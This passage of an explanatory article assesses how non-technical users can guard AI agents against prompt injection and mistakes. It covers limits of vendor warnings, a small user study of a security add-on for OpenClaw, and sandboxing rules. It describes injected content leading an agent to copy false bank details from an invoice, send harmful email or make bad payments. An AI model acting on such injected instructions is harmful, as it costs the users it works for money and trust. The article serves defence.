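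HAT-Lab supports Willison's objection, because people noticed few attacks even with regular warnings. Anthropic could reply that it also trains Claude to resist injections, scans outside text and checks actions in Auto mode, so the user is only one of several protections. People can also spot some of Anthropic's warning signs without technical knowledge. For example, the bookkeeper could recognise that sorting invoices shouldn't involve visiting an unfamiliar website.

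But an attack may produce no such sign, for example when the agent copies false bank details from an invoice it was supposed to read. The agent could also send a harmful email before the bookkeeper understands what is happening. For scheduled tasks, Anthropic advises users to review the results after each run, but by then the agent may already have made a bad payment.

Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including sending messages, making purchases and running scheduled tasks, even though they aren't expected to check its individual commands. The banks in Herley's example bore most fraud losses, so they had a direct financial reason to prevent fraud. Anthropic has a reputation to protect, but its guidance doesn't offer to refund users' losses in a comparable way.

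Advice from other sources can be worse. Tom's Guide's *Stop letting AI 'read' for you* recommends copying a document's text into a new chat instead of uploading the file, to avoid carrying over hidden instructions. This may not work, because the copied text can contain the same instructions. A new chat without access to mail or files would be safer, but the protection would come from the lack of access rather than the copying. The article's advice to review a draft before sending it is more useful, though the article gives no evidence that people would notice a false detail.

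### A guided security check

Software could instead guide people through specific safety settings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) tested this with 10 volunteers who had no professional programming or computer administration experience. Only one had used an AI agent before.

The volunteers used Aegis4All, an add-on the researchers had written for OpenClaw. They typed "safe check" to get a list of problems and a score out of 100. Two other commands added safety rules to the agent's instruction files and displayed guides for fixing the problems. The volunteers then applied fixes and ran the check again.

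All 10 people completed the check and fixed at least one problem, and the average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six of the seven who understood the guides fixed everything they were asked to fix, but none of the three who found the guides confusing did. The check was easy to run, and the main difficulty was understanding its advice.

The volunteers also rated their own knowledge and attitudes before and after the task:

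| Self-rating, out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of risks | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Ability to check their own system | 2.90 | 3.60 |
| Ability to verify a fix | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| Confidence in changing settings | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| Average of all eight questions | 3.29 | 3.61 |

Some people said the exercise had shown them how much they didn't know, which could explain the lower rating for risk awareness. But an average fall of 0.2 among ten people is only two points in total, so one or two answers could have caused it. The questionnaire also measured how much people thought they knew, and nobody tested their knowledge.

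Seven volunteers gave higher ratings overall and three gave lower ones. If each person had been equally likely to go up or down, seven or more would have gone up about 17% of the time. The study also had no control group, and any guided task might have made people feel more capable. Everyone completed the check, but that result is consistent with a true rate of about 70% among similar users.

Ten people are enough to show that a lay user can complete such a check and that confusing instructions are a serious obstacle, but too few to estimate how much the add-on helps. The score is also an indirect measure of safety, because it counts settings and nobody attacked the volunteers' agents. The model can still fail to follow the rules that Aegis4All adds to the instruction files, since they are only requests.

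Users also have to decide whether to trust the add-on itself. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis by Koc and others of 67,453 submissions to OpenClaw's add-on store. Of the add-ons that at least one of three security scanners flagged as malicious, all three flagged only 0.69%. If specialised scanners disagree this often, a lay user has little chance of judging an add-on's safety from its description.

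### A few practical rules

The most useful rules limit the damage an agent can do without requiring the user's constant attention. People can follow some of these rules just once, when they set up a task, and save their attention for the few decisions that matter most.

| Rule | Why it should help | Tested on lay users? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a separate folder with copies of the files it needs | Its file tools can't damage the originals | No |
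| Keep backups where the agent can't change them | The user can recover files after a mistake | Not with agents |
| Don't let an agent that reads outside content send messages or make payments | An injected instruction has fewer ways to cause direct harm | No |
| Use settings to require approval for sending and deleting | The software enforces the limit even if the model forgets an instruction | Partly: in Yan's simulation, people outside the software industry still approved many unwanted actions |
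| Confirm new bank details using a phone number already on record | The check doesn't depend on the document or the agent | Not with agents |

The first three rules follow from how agents work, but the studies behind them tested software or collected reports of damage, mostly from programmers. Those studies don't show whether lay users would set up the folder correctly or keep following the rules after months without a problem. The guided check had lay participants, but it tested a different set of precautions for OpenClaw.

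Small mistakes can defeat these rules. For example, a backup inside the connected folder is no protection if the agent deletes the whole folder.

The bookkeeper could copy one month's invoices into a new folder, connect only that folder, and give the agent no access to email or banking, including through a signed-in browser. They would then check the summary and send it themselves.
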